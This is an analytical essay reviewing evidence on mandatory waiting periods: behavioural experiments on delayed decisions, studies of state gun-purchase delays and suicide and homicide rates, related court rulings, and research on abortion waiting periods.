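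A full day's delay reduced rejections much less than Grimm and Mengel's ten minutes did. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, ran the ultimatum game online with 1,250 people, nine in ten of them students. Proposers could offer an even split of 10 euros or keep 8 and offer 2. Some participants played for cash, others for lottery tickets worth one euro each on average, with six prizes of 500 euros. After answering, responders learned that they would get an email 24 hours later and could then change their answer. In the cash version, 40 of the 94 responders who were offered 2 euros rejected it at first, and 37 of the 94 rejected it after a day. In the lottery version, rejections fell from 31 of 112 to 23.

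Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when people see the stakes as high.

 

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. In the lottery version, eleven people switched from rejecting to accepting and three switched the other way. That imbalance is significant at the 5 percent level in a one-sided test (p = 0.029) but not in a two-sided test (p of about 0.057). Rejections fell by 7 percentage points with lottery tickets and by 3 with cash, and the difference between those drops is smaller than its standard error.

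The design also had no group that reconsidered immediately, so a change of mind could have come from the day's wait or from being asked twice. These responders had already committed themselves, like a buyer with a withdrawal right, whereas Grimm and Mengel's responders had not yet answered. People dislike reversing themselves, which may partly explain why the day's wait had so little effect. Neither experiment directly compares waiting before a decision with reconsidering after one.

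### Sooner and later rewards

Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016), in *Waiting to Choose*, separated the parts of a delay more carefully. They hired 122 people on Mechanical Turk, an online labor market, to count the zeros in tables of digits, which takes about a minute per table. Each worker divided the job between two one-hour work periods. Postponing usually meant more work, since 40 tables in the first period could become 45, 50 or 60 in the second, though in one option the number stayed at 40. Workers were paid $20 and the session lasted the same amount of time whatever they chose.

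The four groups differed in when they saw the options, when they chose and when the work began. The last column gives the average number of tables, out of 40, that each group assigned to the first work period.

| Group | Saw the options | Chose | Work began | Tables in first period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | At the start | At the start | At once | 30.4 |
| Waiting period | At the start | After an hour | At once after choosing | 35.4 |
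| Delay control | After an hour | After an hour | At once after choosing | 29.1 |
| Commitment | At the start | At the start | An hour after choosing | 31.6 |

Making workers wait an hour after they learned their options raised early work by about 17 percent (p = 0.02). An hour's wait before they learned the options had no such effect. Moving all the work an hour later added only about one table, which could easily be chance, and the waiting-period group still did significantly more early work than the commitment group (p = 0.04).

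The waiting-period group made a fresh decision just before the work started, and chose more patiently than people who had committed themselves an hour ahead. This is hard to reconcile with the present-bias model, in which a fresh decision at the end of a wait undoes the wait's benefit.

Imas and colleagues suggest that people use the wait to imagine how each option will feel. Each attempt produces a rough estimate of a future drawback, and people give rough estimates less weight. In a simple version of the model, where one attempt is as uncertain as the person's starting guess, people count the drawback at half its true size after one attempt and at two-thirds after two. They therefore look less short-sighted after thinking, although their underlying patience has not changed.

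The result when postponing carried no penalty fits this account less well. The wait still raised early work by about four tables. That increase was not statistically significant, but it also did not differ significantly from the increases where postponing carried a penalty. Some workers may simply have wanted to get the job over with.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 72 people in a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, again comparing those who chose at once with those who waited. Early work was 14 percent higher in the group that waited. Participants could not use phones or talk to each other, so advice from friends is unlikely to explain the difference. Both groups also scored nearly the same on puzzles designed to tempt people into a quick wrong answer, which participants had not seen before the wait. The wait seems to have improved people's thinking about the choice they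 knew was coming, without making them more careful in general. This suggests that a legal waiting period would work better if people received the full terms at the start.

In a field test, Imas and colleagues gave 258 customers of a small grocery store in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, a coupon for flour. It was worth one bag on the first day the customer could use it and one more bag each day after that, up to five. The single bag was taken by 25 percent of the customers who could redeem the coupon immediately, compared with 9 percent of those who had to wait until the next day.

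The comparison is imperfect because customers in the first group were already in the store, so taking one bag saved them a trip, and they might have doubted that the store would honor the coupon later. Imas and colleagues measured distance from the store, access to food and trust in others, and adjusting for these did not shrink the effect. They still treat the result as supporting evidence for the better-controlled studies. Only one customer, who was in the waiting group, never redeemed the coupon. Most customers visited the store every day, so returning was little trouble.

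### Subsidies for healthy food

Brownback, Imas and Kuhn (2020), in *Behavioral Food Subsidies*, tested a waiting period after which coming back took more effort. They recruited low-income shoppers across the United States through a smartphone app and offered most of them 30 percent off fruit and vegetables, up to $10 per trip. Some shoppers learned about the discount only in the store. Others learned about it from a task they had to complete on their phones 4 to 48 hours before shopping. Some groups could choose a discount on baked goods instead.

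Across all the groups, the wait added $1.46 per trip to spending on fruit and vegetables, about 28 percent of what the discount added. The 61 percent figure in the paper's summary combines the effects of the wait, having a choice of discount, and making that choice early. In the simplest comparison, between shoppers who had no choice of discount, the wait added $1.14, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.34).

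In the same comparison, shoppers with a wait completed fewer subsidized trips. They averaged 2.56 out of a possible four, compared with 3.04 for shoppers without a wait. Multiplying trips by average spending per trip gives about $31 of recorded fruit and vegetables per shopper with the wait and $34 without it. Shoppers who dropped out presumably still bought vegetables elsewhere, so this does not show that they ate fewer. But they did miss discounts, and an analysis of spending per completed trip leaves out that loss.

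### Time, reflection and postponed rewards

A delay can work because time passes, because people reconsider the choice, or because the reward comes later. The online experiment by Imas and colleagues is the only one here that varies all three. Its delay-control group waited without having the options to consider, while people in the commitment group had their work postponed but did not have to wait before choosing.

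The other designs do less to separate the possible causes of a delay's effect. In Grimm and Mengel's experiment, both groups went through the same stages and filled in the same questionnaire, and differed only in whether they answered before or after the questionnaire. This isolates the effect of a break before answering, but responders could have spent the break calming down or thinking about the money. The coupon experiment combined the wait with different travel costs. In the supermarket experiment, people shopped and ate in the usual order, but those in the waiting groups heard about the discount twice and had time to plan their meals.

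*Delaying and Motivating Decisions in the (Bully) Dictator Game* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of waiting separately from the effect of having to give a reason. In an online experiment, 1,022 people divided 60 cents between themselves and a stranger, who had no say. A third could decide at once, a third had to wait 40 seconds, and a third had to spend the 40 seconds writing a reason for their choice. Those who wrote a reason kept less for themselves than those who decided at once, but those who only waited did not. Forty seconds is very short, and having to justify a choice can make people think about how it looks as well as what they want. Still, the result suggests that a rule requiring reflection could have effects that a wait alone does not, possibly including some that lawmakers did not intend.

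### The right to return goods

Withdrawal rights raise the opposite concern, that people buy more readily when they can easily change their minds. *The Effect of Return Policy Leniency on Consumer Purchase and Return Decisions* (Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling, 2016) pooled earlier studies and found that lenient policies increase purchases more than returns. Generous refunds and easy procedures mainly increased purchases. Covering more kinds of goods increased returns, while longer deadlines reduced them.

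The finding on deadlines fits the earlier account of procrastination and attachment, and it suggests that a longer withdrawal period does not always give more protection. But a statutory right could affect purchases less than a voluntary policy does, because a right that every shop must grant does not signal quality.

Keeping a product does not prove that the buyer is happy with it, and the option to return it may reduce satisfaction. In *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert had photography students choose one of two of their own prints to keep. Students who could still swap prints for a few days liked their choice less than students whose choice was final, and people generally failed to predict this. The students seem to have talked themselves into liking their choice more once they could no longer change it, whereas Eidenmüller worried that buyers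 do this with bad purchases during the withdrawal period.

### Limits of the experiments

Apart from the long-shot lottery prizes, the stakes were small amounts: a few euros, some flour, a grocery discount or an hour of tedious work. Many participants were students or regular online workers, although the shoppers in Bukavu and the United States were neither. The delay experiments mainly measured the choice itself, so they cannot show whether a wait reduced later regret.

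The waits lasted from 40 seconds to about two days, while most of the laws require three to thirty days. Longer waits may not help proportionally more. In *Not Too Long, Not Too Short* (2024), 100 people wrote brief opinions after reflecting for different lengths of time. There was a best length, and extra time mainly helped people who had been taking less than that. Imas and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who learned of a decision a month ahead chose more patiently, but in a month people also talk to others and learn new facts. Imas and colleagues leave open how long a wait should be and whether it becomes less effective with repeated use.

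None of the participants faced anything like sterilization or a suicidal crisis, and researchers could not ethically assign people to such choices at random. Anger at a stingy stranger may fade within ten minutes, but that is little evidence of how long despair lasts, or of what people do if they are still in despair when a waiting period ends.

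## Gun purchase delays: comparisons between states

States have changed their gun purchase rules at different times, so researchers can compare deaths before and after the changes. The drawback is that states choose their own laws, often for reasons related to how many guns they have and how many people die.

A simple comparison of states with and without waiting periods is of little use. In 2020, the firearm suicide rate ranged from 1.8 per 100,000 people in New Jersey and Massachusetts to 20.9 in Wyoming, according to the research review *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*. According to the review, states with strict gun laws also tend to have fewer guns. RAND (2026), a policy research organization, reports that differences in household gun ownership are associated with 60 percent of the variation in suicide rates between states. New Jersey's low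 rate could reflect its laws, its low gun ownership, or the politics behind both.

### How difference-in-differences works

The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares changes rather than levels. Suppose state A has 10 firearm suicides per 100,000 people before it adopts a waiting period and 9.8 afterwards. Over the same years, the rate in state B, which never has a waiting period, rises from 6.0 to 6.4. The estimated effect is

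(9.8 − 10.0) − (6.4 − 6.0) = −0.6 per 100,000

On this reasoning, State A's rate would have been 10.4 without the law, so the waiting period cut firearm suicides by about 6 percent. State A started with a higher rate than State B, but this does not affect the estimate.

The estimate depends on A and B following the same trend if neither had changed its law. Nobody can observe that, though researchers can check whether the two moved together beforehand. The assumption fails if A also expanded its mental health services that year, or if B lost a large employer. The estimate also depends on whether "the same trend" means the same absolute change in the death rate or the same percentage change. B's rate rose by 6.7 percent, and an equal percentage rise would have taken A to about 10.7, which makes the estimated effect about 8 percent instead of 6.

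### The Brady Act as a test

The Brady Act provided a large test in 1994, when states without equivalent rules had to adopt its background check and waiting period. Ludwig and Cook (2000), in *Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act*, compared changes in homicide and suicide rates between 1990–1993 and 1994–1997 in the 32 affected states with those in the other 18 and the District of Columbia. They concentrated on victims aged 21 or over, partly because dealers could not legally sell handguns to anyone younger and partly because gun homicides of younger people had already been rising faster in the unaffected states for years.

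Among all adults, neither homicide nor suicide changed significantly. But among people aged 55 or over, firearm suicides fell by 0.92 per 100,000, or about 6 percent, relative to the comparison states. Ludwig and Cook had expected the effect to be clearest in this group because older people had higher suicide rates and owned fewer guns.

Five of the 32 states had to change their background checks but not their waiting periods. Some already had a wait of at least five days, and others introduced instant checks almost immediately. In those five states, firearm suicides among older people fell by 0.17 per 100,000, compared with 1.03 in the other 27. This suggests that the wait mattered more than the check. But five states provide little data, and the 95 percent confidence interval for them ran from a fall of 1.09 to a rise of 0.75, which includes the fall of 1.03 seen in the other 27.

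The homicide result is just as uncertain. Ludwig and Cook's interval for the proportional change in adult gun homicides ran from a fall of about 28 percent to a rise of about 12 percent. They also point out that if the act reduced the supply of guns trafficked to states that already had strict laws, homicides could have fallen in both groups of states, and the comparison would miss that effect.

### Longer records of state laws

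*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) analyzes every change in state waiting periods from 1970 to 2014. It estimates that a waiting period reduces gun homicides by about 17 percent and gun suicides by 7 to 11 percent, depending on which other factors it adjusts for. For an average state, that is about 36 fewer gun homicides and 22 to 35 fewer gun suicides a year.

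Luca and colleagues then repeated the test on the Brady years alone, after reclassifying 16 states. Some states that Ludwig and Cook had counted as newly affected already had a waiting period, and others had avoided one by setting up instant checks. Under the new classification, the act created a wait in 19 states, where gun homicides fell by 17 percent and gun suicides by 6 percent. Luca and colleagues take the matching homicide figures from the two tests as confirmation, but the Brady changes are also part of the 45-year record, so the tests are not independent. The contrast with Ludwig and Cook's results also shows that the estimates depend heavily on classifying the states correctly.

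The suicide estimate did not hold up when Luca and colleagues allowed each state its own long-run trend, while the homicide estimate barely changed.

In *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (2018), Edwards, Nesson and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion about which deaths the laws prevent. They studied 1990 to 2013 and counted any legal delay in buying a handgun, including the time it takes to get a permit. In an early version of the paper, a delay reduced firearm suicides by about 3 percent and had no significant effect on homicides. A University of Alabama at Birmingham summary of the published version gives a range of 2 to 5 percent for suicides and quotes an estimate that about 600 fewer people a year would die if the 32 states without a delay adopted one.

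Edwards and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that waiting periods have a large effect on homicide. A wait can interrupt a killing only if the killer would have bought a gun from a dealer shortly beforehand, and most criminals report getting their guns by theft or from relatives, friends or private sellers. A wait might also leave fewer guns in circulation, which could affect homicides however the killer got the gun, but Edwards and colleagues doubt that a few days' delay deters many buyers.

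Homicides without a gun did not change, which supports Luca and colleagues' result, because a general improvement in policing or the economy should have reduced both kinds. However, the American homicide wave that peaked in the early 1990s consisted mostly of gun killings, and it rose and fell at different times in different places. A state that adopted a waiting period near its local peak would have seen gun homicides fall anyway. Luca and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for changes in policing, drug use or lead exposure that varied between states.

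### Why earlier estimates may be too high

All three teams used conventional difference-in-differences, which has a flaw when states change their laws at different times. The method averages many smaller comparisons, and in some of them a state that already has the law serves as the control for a state that adopts it later. This can distort the result unless the law's effect is the same in every state and constant over time.

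For example, suppose that suicide rates in two states would be flat without a waiting period. The early state's waiting period prevents 0.6 deaths per 100,000 people at first but only 0.2 some years later, when the late state adopts one that prevents 0.6. Over that time, the early state's rate rises by 0.4 and the late state's falls by 0.6, so the comparison gives an estimate of 1.0 death prevented per 100,000 for the late state's law, which actually prevented 0.6. If the early law's effect had grown instead, the comparison would have underestimated the late law's effect.

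Donohue, Cai and Ravi (2023), in *Age and Suicide Impulsivity*, removed these comparisons. For each change in the law between 1987 and 2019, they built a separate dataset covering the five years before the change and the five years beginning with it. They compared states that adopted a delay only with states that never had one, and states that repealed a delay only with states that always had one. They stacked the datasets and estimated a single average effect. The counties they studied contain about 85 percent of the American population. The table shows the estimated fall in firearm suicides under each method.

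| Age group | Conventional method | Stacked method |
|---|---|---|
| All adults 21 and over | 7.0% | 3.3% |
| 21–34 | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 35–54 | 10.3% | 2.7% (not significant) |
| 55 and over | 5.7% | 2.4% (not significant) |

The stacked method cuts the overall estimate by more than half. Donohue and colleagues conclude that earlier research may have overstated the benefit. Their comparison with that research is suggestive but not conclusive, because they used different data and controls. The stacked estimate also covers only a few years after each change, so it would miss a benefit that took longer to build up. Edwards and colleagues had already estimated about 3 percent with the conventional method, so its flaw probably did not inflate every earlier figure by the same amount.

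The correction matters at least as much for homicide, but Donohue and colleagues examined only suicide, as did the two more recent studies below. The 17 percent estimate for gun homicides therefore still comes from the conventional method.

### State borders, adoption and repeal

In *Do Gun‐Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?*, Arnold and Priestley (2025) used county death records from 1991 to 2019 and found that waiting periods reduced firearm suicides by about 5 percent and all suicides by about 2 percent. They adjusted for other policies using a database of 134 kinds of gun law, according to *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026), a summary by ICPSR, the social science data archive that distributes the database. They estimated that there would have been roughly 870 fewer firearm suicides in 2019 if the remaining states had adopted waiting periods, the blog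 Healthcare Economist (2025) reports.

Suicides did not fall significantly in counties within 50 miles of a state without a waiting period. Counties farther away accounted for the overall decline. The natural explanation is that people near the border buy their guns in the neighboring state.

Federal law makes it hard to avoid a waiting period by buying a gun from a dealer in another state. Dealers may not hand over a handgun to a resident of another state, and may sell them a rifle or shotgun only if the sale complies with the laws of both states. The border effect would therefore have to come from private sales, unlawful purchases, or dealers who ignore the waiting period in the buyer's home state. Border counties may also differ from other counties in ways unrelated to gun shops. A significant fall in one group of counties and a non-significant fall in another also do not prove that the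 two falls differ.

*The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) reports the largest estimates, based on county records from 1959 to 2019. It found that adopting a waiting period reduced firearm suicides by 12 percent and repealing one increased them by 4.5 percent. The study used a method designed to avoid the problem with staggered laws, and several alternative methods gave similar results. Even so, there are good reasons to trust the 12 percent estimate less than the smaller ones.

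Some of the figures reported by Hadah and colleagues are inconsistent. They report that waiting periods prevented 25 firearm suicides per 100,000 people aged 55 or over, which they describe as a 40 percent fall. But they give the average rate for that age group as 24.99, so a fall of 25 per 100,000 would have eliminated firearm suicide among older people. The estimate is also not statistically significant (p = 0.18). After states repealed their waiting periods, firearm suicides in the same age group fell by 5.1 percent, although they should have risen if waiting periods prevent suicides.

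Suicides without a gun are a useful check, since a wait for guns should not reduce them. After repeals, they rose by 12.6 percent, almost three times as much as firearm suicides did. Non-gun suicides also fell among men, white people and older adults when states adopted a wait. Something other than the wait was probably changing in these states at the same time. Hadah and colleagues suggest that other laws or mental health spending may account for part of the effect.

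They also estimate that waiting periods prevent about 3,000 deaths a year. That is roughly the fall of 0.92 per 100,000 applied to the entire American population, although most Americans live in states without a waiting period. The figure is better read as an estimate of how many deaths would be prevented each year if every state had one.

| Study | Years compared | Firearm suicides | Other suicides | Homicides |
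|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ludwig and Cook | 1990–1997 | Down about 6% at 55 and over; no significant change for all adults | No significant change | No significant change |
| Luca and colleagues | 1970–2014 | Down 7–11% | Some models suggest a partial shift to other methods | Gun homicides down about 17% |
| Edwards and colleagues | 1990–2013 | Down about 3% | No significant change | No significant change |
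| Donohue and colleagues | 1987–2019 | Down 3.3% | No significant change | Not studied |
| Arnold and Priestley | 1991–2019 | Down about 5% | All suicides down about 2% | Not studied |
| Hadah and colleagues | 1959–2019 | Down 12% on adoption; up 4.5% on repeal | Up 0.6% on adoption; up 12.6% on repeal | Not studied |

A 3 to 5 percent fall in firearm suicides seems the most credible estimate. This is about as large an effect as one could reasonably expect, because a waiting period can only help people who would otherwise use a gun bought in the previous few days.

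### RAND's ratings

RAND has graded gun policy research for a decade, and the fifth and last scheduled edition of its review, *The Science of Gun Policy*, came out in January 2026. It draws on 207 studies of 18 types of gun policy. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that the review found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides and total homicides, and limited evidence that they reduce total suicides and firearm homicides. RAND had announced the same two moderate ratings in *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information for Policy Decisions* (2020).

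A moderate rating means, roughly, that at least two studies found significant effects in the same direction and no equally strong study contradicted them. It indicates confidence in the direction of an effect but does not measure its size. The evidence for total homicides is rated higher than the evidence for gun homicides, even though a wait for guns should reduce total homicides only by reducing gun homicides. The likely reason is that different studies measured different outcomes, so the ratings do not describe how the laws work.

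RAND researchers Schell, Smart and Morral (2022) argue in *Suggestions for Estimating the Effects of State Gun Policies* that many results from even the best studies rest on methods that find significant effects too often and probably give biased estimates. They also warn that many studies have too little data to detect realistic effects, so the effects they do detect tend to be exaggerated. Suppose a law really reduces deaths by 2 percent and a study's standard error is 2 percentage points. The study's estimate is then significant only if it reaches about 4 percent, so any significant benefit it finds is at least about twice the true effect.

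They recommend treating studies of a single state as exploratory. Hadah and colleagues cite one, Oliphant's 2022 study of Wisconsin, which found that suicide rates rose after the state repealed its 48-hour wait. The result agrees with the larger studies, but other events in the state around that time could also explain the rise. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, a broader survey, describes a recent review of 27 firearm studies. The review linked restrictions to fewer suicides but noted that the effects were small and the studies' methods had serious weaknesses.

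### Whether the delay itself prevents deaths

Waiting periods would not reduce the total number of suicides if people simply switched to another method. Ludwig and Cook found some sign of switching among older people. Firearm suicides fell by 0.92 per 100,000 and suicides by other methods rose by 0.38, which would offset about two-fifths of the reduction, although the rise was not statistically significant. Neither Edwards and colleagues nor Donohue and colleagues found a significant rise in suicides by other methods.

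Guns accounted for 53 percent of American suicides in 2020, so the 5 percent fall in firearm suicides that Arnold and Priestley found would have reduced all suicides by about 2.7 percent if nobody had switched to another method. They found a reduction of about 2 percent. Substitution may therefore have cancelled about a quarter of the benefit, but both estimates are so imprecise that there may have been none. Most of the prevented firearm suicides do not seem to have been replaced by suicides using other methods. According to UAB's summary, only about one in ten people who survive a suicide attempt later die by suicide, so getting someone through a crisis usually has a lasting effect.

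If purchase delays work by keeping guns away from people who have none, they should do less where more people already own guns. Donohue and colleagues tested this with state-level estimates of household ownership and found that delays reduced firearm suicides less in states with more gun-owning households. This is some of the better evidence for that explanation. Hadah and colleagues' finding of a 37 percent fall among white people fits poorly with this explanation, as they acknowledge, because white Americans are more likely to own a gun already.

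The evidence on age is less consistent. Donohue and colleagues argue that young adults benefit most because they act more on impulse. Their estimates by single year of age show a fall of about 9 percent for the youngest adults, shrinking to zero by about age 75. When they used arrests for drunk driving to account for local trends in risky behavior, the fall at ages 21 to 34 was about 10 percent. But Ludwig and Cook found a clear effect only among people aged 55 or over. When Donohue and colleagues account for gun ownership, the differences they find between age groups are no longer statistically significant. They also define an impulsive suicide as one that a delay in getting a gun would prevent, so if delays have a larger effect among the young, their suicides count as more impulsive by definition, whatever their state of mind.

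The effect of the waiting period's length is even less certain. Donohue and colleagues cite research finding that intense suicidal thinking lasted only a few hours on average, which would favor short waits. Hadah and colleagues report that each extra day reduced firearm suicides by 0.74 percent, but that estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, and they call it suggestive. For older people, their model gives a reduction of 22.5 percent per day, which would imply an impossible reduction of more than 100 percent for a five-day wait. These results are a poor basis for choosing seven days over three.

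In many of the studies, the effect of waiting is also hard to separate from the effects of the laws that come with it. The Brady Act introduced background checks and waiting periods together. Luca, Edwards and Donohue and their colleagues all counted permit requirements as delays, but getting a permit can also involve fingerprints, a training course or a visit to the police, so people who give up may not have been deterred by the delay alone. Luca and colleagues report, however, that waiting periods also had an effect in states without permit requirements. Hadah and colleagues counted only explicit waiting periods, which left some states with slow permit systems in their comparison group.

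The distinction between waiting periods and permits matters because the evidence on permits seems to be getting stronger. RAND's latest edition reports greater confidence that permit laws reduce homicides. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a review of studies that build an artificial comparison state from several real ones, found compelling evidence for purchase licensing but mixed results for other gun laws. Psychiatric News reports that a study in JAMA Network Open linked permits, waiting periods and concealed-carry licenses to lower firearm suicide rates. Daniel Webster, a gun policy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, objected in the gun violence news outlet The Trace (2020) that RAND's categories combine distinct laws. Averaging across these laws could overstate the effect of a waiting period alone and understate the effect of a permit.

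### The burden on buyers

These studies count deaths but do not measure the burden on people who wait. Luca and colleagues note that a waiting period does not restrict who can own a gun, and Hadah and colleagues call the burden on lawful buyers minimal. That is probably true for someone who lives near a shop and wants a second hunting rifle. But a buyer two hours from the nearest dealer must make the trip twice, and someone who works long shifts may struggle to collect the gun before the background check expires.

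Counting uncollected guns would not show why the buyers never returned. Some may have come through a crisis or lost interest, while others may have been unable to get a day off.

Ludwig and Cook estimate that about 10 million guns change hands each year, about 60 percent of them through licensed dealers. Edwards and colleagues' figures suggest that delaying those 6 million sales would prevent 600 deaths, or one for every 10,000 sales. Hadah and colleagues value a prevented death at $13.7 million, the US Department of Transportation's figure. That makes the benefit about $1,370 per delayed sale, or about $685 if dealers now sell twice as many guns. An extra trip usually costs much less. This rough estimate excludes any effect on homicide and assumes that the wait itself causes no deaths.

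Gun owners object to describing delay as a mere inconvenience, and this is the main point in dispute. A person who has just left a violent partner may want a gun immediately, and a wait of several days covers a period when the danger may be high. The case of Carol Bowne, a New Jersey woman with a restraining order against a former boyfriend, illustrates the objection. He killed her in 2015 while she was waiting for a handgun permit she had requested about six weeks earlier. Her wait was due to an overdue permit decision rather than a fixed cooling-off period, and nobody can know whether a gun would have saved her.

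Others reply that the gun may endanger the person who buys it. The suicide-policy review cited at the start of this section describes strong evidence that a gun in the home increases the risk of suicide, and a violent partner who still has access to the home could use the gun against its owner. But average risks are a poor guide to the risk for a particular buyer who lives alone, has training and faces a specific threat. It is also hard to tell from studies of gun owners whether the gun caused the harm, since people who buy a gun because they are in danger would be more likely to die by violence even if the gun helped. RAND still lists defensive gun use as one of the major gaps in research.

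Waiting periods delay dangerous buyers as well. In a violent relationship, the person trying to buy a gun quickly could be the victim or the abuser, and a dealer may have no way to tell which. RAND finds moderate evidence that barring people under domestic violence restraining orders from having guns reduces killings by intimate partners, but that evidence is about a targeted ban rather than a general delay.

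State homicide figures include people who died because they could not get a gun in time. If waiting periods caused many such deaths, homicides should rise after states adopt them, and none of the studies here found a significant rise. This is reassuring about total homicides, but it does not rule out a small number of deaths among threatened buyers, because a larger number of prevented killings or ordinary yearly variation could hide them.

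An exemption for threatened buyers could help, but the Brady Act's exemption required a written police statement. People whom the police have already failed to protect have the most trouble getting one quickly. An exemption based on the buyer's word alone would be faster, but someone in a suicidal crisis or planning an attack could also use it.

### The courts

In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a law restricting conduct covered by the Second Amendment is valid only if it is consistent with the country's historical tradition of firearm regulation. Courts therefore no longer decide gun cases by weighing a law's benefits against its burdens, and a law that fails the historical test is invalid even if evidence shows that it saves lives. The main legal questions about waiting periods are now whether the right to "keep and bear" arms includes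 getting them without delay, and whether any historical laws are similar enough to justify a waiting period.

Two federal appeals courts have reached opposite results. In *Ortega v. Grisham*, decided in August 2025, a Tenth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 that New Mexico's seven-day wait was probably unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that people cannot keep or bear arms without acquiring them, and it found no historical tradition of making all buyers wait, including those who have already passed a background check. The dissenting judge considered the wait a condition on commercial sales, a type of rule the Supreme Court has described as presumptively lawful.

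Maine adopted a 72-hour wait after a gunman killed 18 people in Lewiston in 2023. A federal district judge blocked the law in February 2025, but the First Circuit ruled for Maine in *Beckwith v. Frey* in April 2026. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2026. Such a refusal sets no precedent, so the two appeals courts still disagreed.

Proceedings over New Mexico's law continued after the Tenth Circuit's decision, and Florida's three-day wait is also in dispute. Florida's constitution requires the wait for handguns, so the legislature cannot abolish it by ordinary statute.

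## Abortion, assisted dying and divorce: does delay change minds or block access?

A fall in suicides after a gun law is welcome whether buyers changed their minds or never returned to the shop. The reason for a fall matters much more with abortion, assisted dying and divorce. Some people reconsider during a wait and no longer want the act. Others still want it but cannot pay for a second trip, miss a legal deadline, become too ill, or have a spouse who refuses to cooperate. A count of completed acts does not separate the two groups, so supporters and opponents of a wait can both cite the same fall as proof that they were right.

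If delay blocks access, it should mostly affect people who are poor, ill or far from help, and the effect should grow with the effort the law demands. If it changes minds, it should do so mostly among people who were unsure at the start, even when waiting takes no effort.

### Abortion: one trip or two

In 2020, 26 US states made women wait between receiving state-required information and having an abortion, most often for 24 hours. Half of these states required women to receive the information in person, which meant two trips to a clinic, while the rest let them receive it remotely and make only one. In *Cooling off or Burdened?*, Myers (2021) compared the two kinds of law by applying difference-in-differences to state records from 1992 to 2018. If time to think changes many minds, both kinds should reduce abortions.

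Only the two-trip laws had a substantial effect. They reduced the abortion rate among residents by 8.9 percent, increased the share of abortions in the second trimester by 19.1 percent, and increased births by 1.5 percent. Births would have risen by about 1.9 percent if every missing abortion had become a birth, so roughly three-quarters of the missing abortions apparently became births. One-trip laws caused a small fall in abortions at first, which mostly disappeared in later years.

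Two-trip laws also involve counseling face to face, which might persuade women more than a phone call does. But persuasion should not depend on how far away the clinic is. Myers found that two-trip laws raised births among women aged 15 to 29 by 2.3 percent in the quarter of counties nearest to a provider and by 7.8 percent in the farthest quarter. The rise was 1.6 percent in the least poor counties and 4.5 percent in the poorest. This is good evidence of obstruction. It doesn't show that nobody reconsidered, and the state-level estimates do not adjust for laws that closed clinics, which some of the same legislatures were passing. (The county analysis does account for distance to the nearest provider.)

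Lindo and Pineda-Torres (2019), in *New Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Waiting Periods for Abortion*, studied a Tennessee law that from May 2015 required in-person counseling by a physician at least 48 hours before an abortion. The share of Tennessee residents' abortions that took place in the second trimester rose from 6.6 percent in the five years before the law to 9.8 percent in 2015–2017, while the share in the comparison states fell slightly. Lindo and Pineda-Torres estimate that the law increased the second-trimester share by 48 to 73 percent, and no comparison state had a relative rise as large.

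In Tennessee, second-trimester abortions rose from 0.59 to 0.68 per 1,000 women while they fell elsewhere, which suggests that their share of all abortions did not rise only because early abortions became rarer. The estimates for this rate are not always statistically significant, and the evidence that the law reduced abortions overall is even weaker.

A two-day waiting period can postpone an abortion by weeks, because the woman has to find a second appointment and arrange another day off. Later abortions cost more and carry greater medical risk, and after a certain point, pills are no longer an option. Lindo and Pineda-Torres calculate that the extra appointment alone could cost up to about $250 in fees, travel and lost wages or childcare, and that a long delay could bring the total to $929 for some women.

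### Women under Utah's 72-hour rule

Surveys can show what individual women wanted, which state totals cannot. Roberts, Turok and Belusa (2016), in *Utah's 72‐Hour Waiting Period for Abortion*, surveyed 500 women at the start of their required information visit and reached 309 of them by phone three weeks later. Of those 309, 86 percent had had an abortion, 8 percent no longer wanted one, 3 percent had miscarried or had not been pregnant, and 2 percent were still trying to get an abortion. One woman was undecided, and one had passed her clinic's gestational limit because of the wait.

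Most of the women had been sure from the beginning. Their average decisional conflict score was 15 on a scale from 0 to 100, where scores under 25 are associated with readiness to act. Of the 27 women who were no longer seeking an abortion, were undecided or had passed the limit for having one, 11 had said at the first visit that they would prefer to have the baby, and 9 had preferred abortion but felt conflicted. Only the other 7, about 2 percent of all the women reached, had been sure they wanted an abortion.

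Roberts and colleagues had no comparison group without a wait in their Utah study, but they cite earlier research in which 2 to 7 percent of women who came to clinics with little or no wait did not go through with an abortion, for whatever reason. The figure in Utah was 14 percent. The difference could reflect a real effect of the law, though some of the Utah women were probably using the information visit to explore their options.

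A person can also both reconsider and face obstacles. Among the 34 women who were still pregnant, 24 said they had changed their minds and 16 cited the cost of the procedure, so at least 6 gave both reasons. By the time one woman had found money, childcare and transport for the second appointment, she was 13 weeks pregnant and no longer felt comfortable having an abortion. In a survey, she could count as someone who changed her mind, even though the delay had turned an early abortion into a later one.

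In *Do 72-Hour Waiting Periods and Two-Visit Requirements for Abortion Affect Women's Certainty?* (Roberts, Belusa and Turok, 2017), 74 percent of women said the wait had no effect on their certainty, 17 percent said it made them more certain and 8 percent said it made them less certain. Among women who were highly conflicted at the start, 33 percent became less certain, compared with 4 percent of those with little conflict. The highly conflicted group included only about two dozen women, but the pattern is consistent with a wait mattering mainly to people who are already in doubt.

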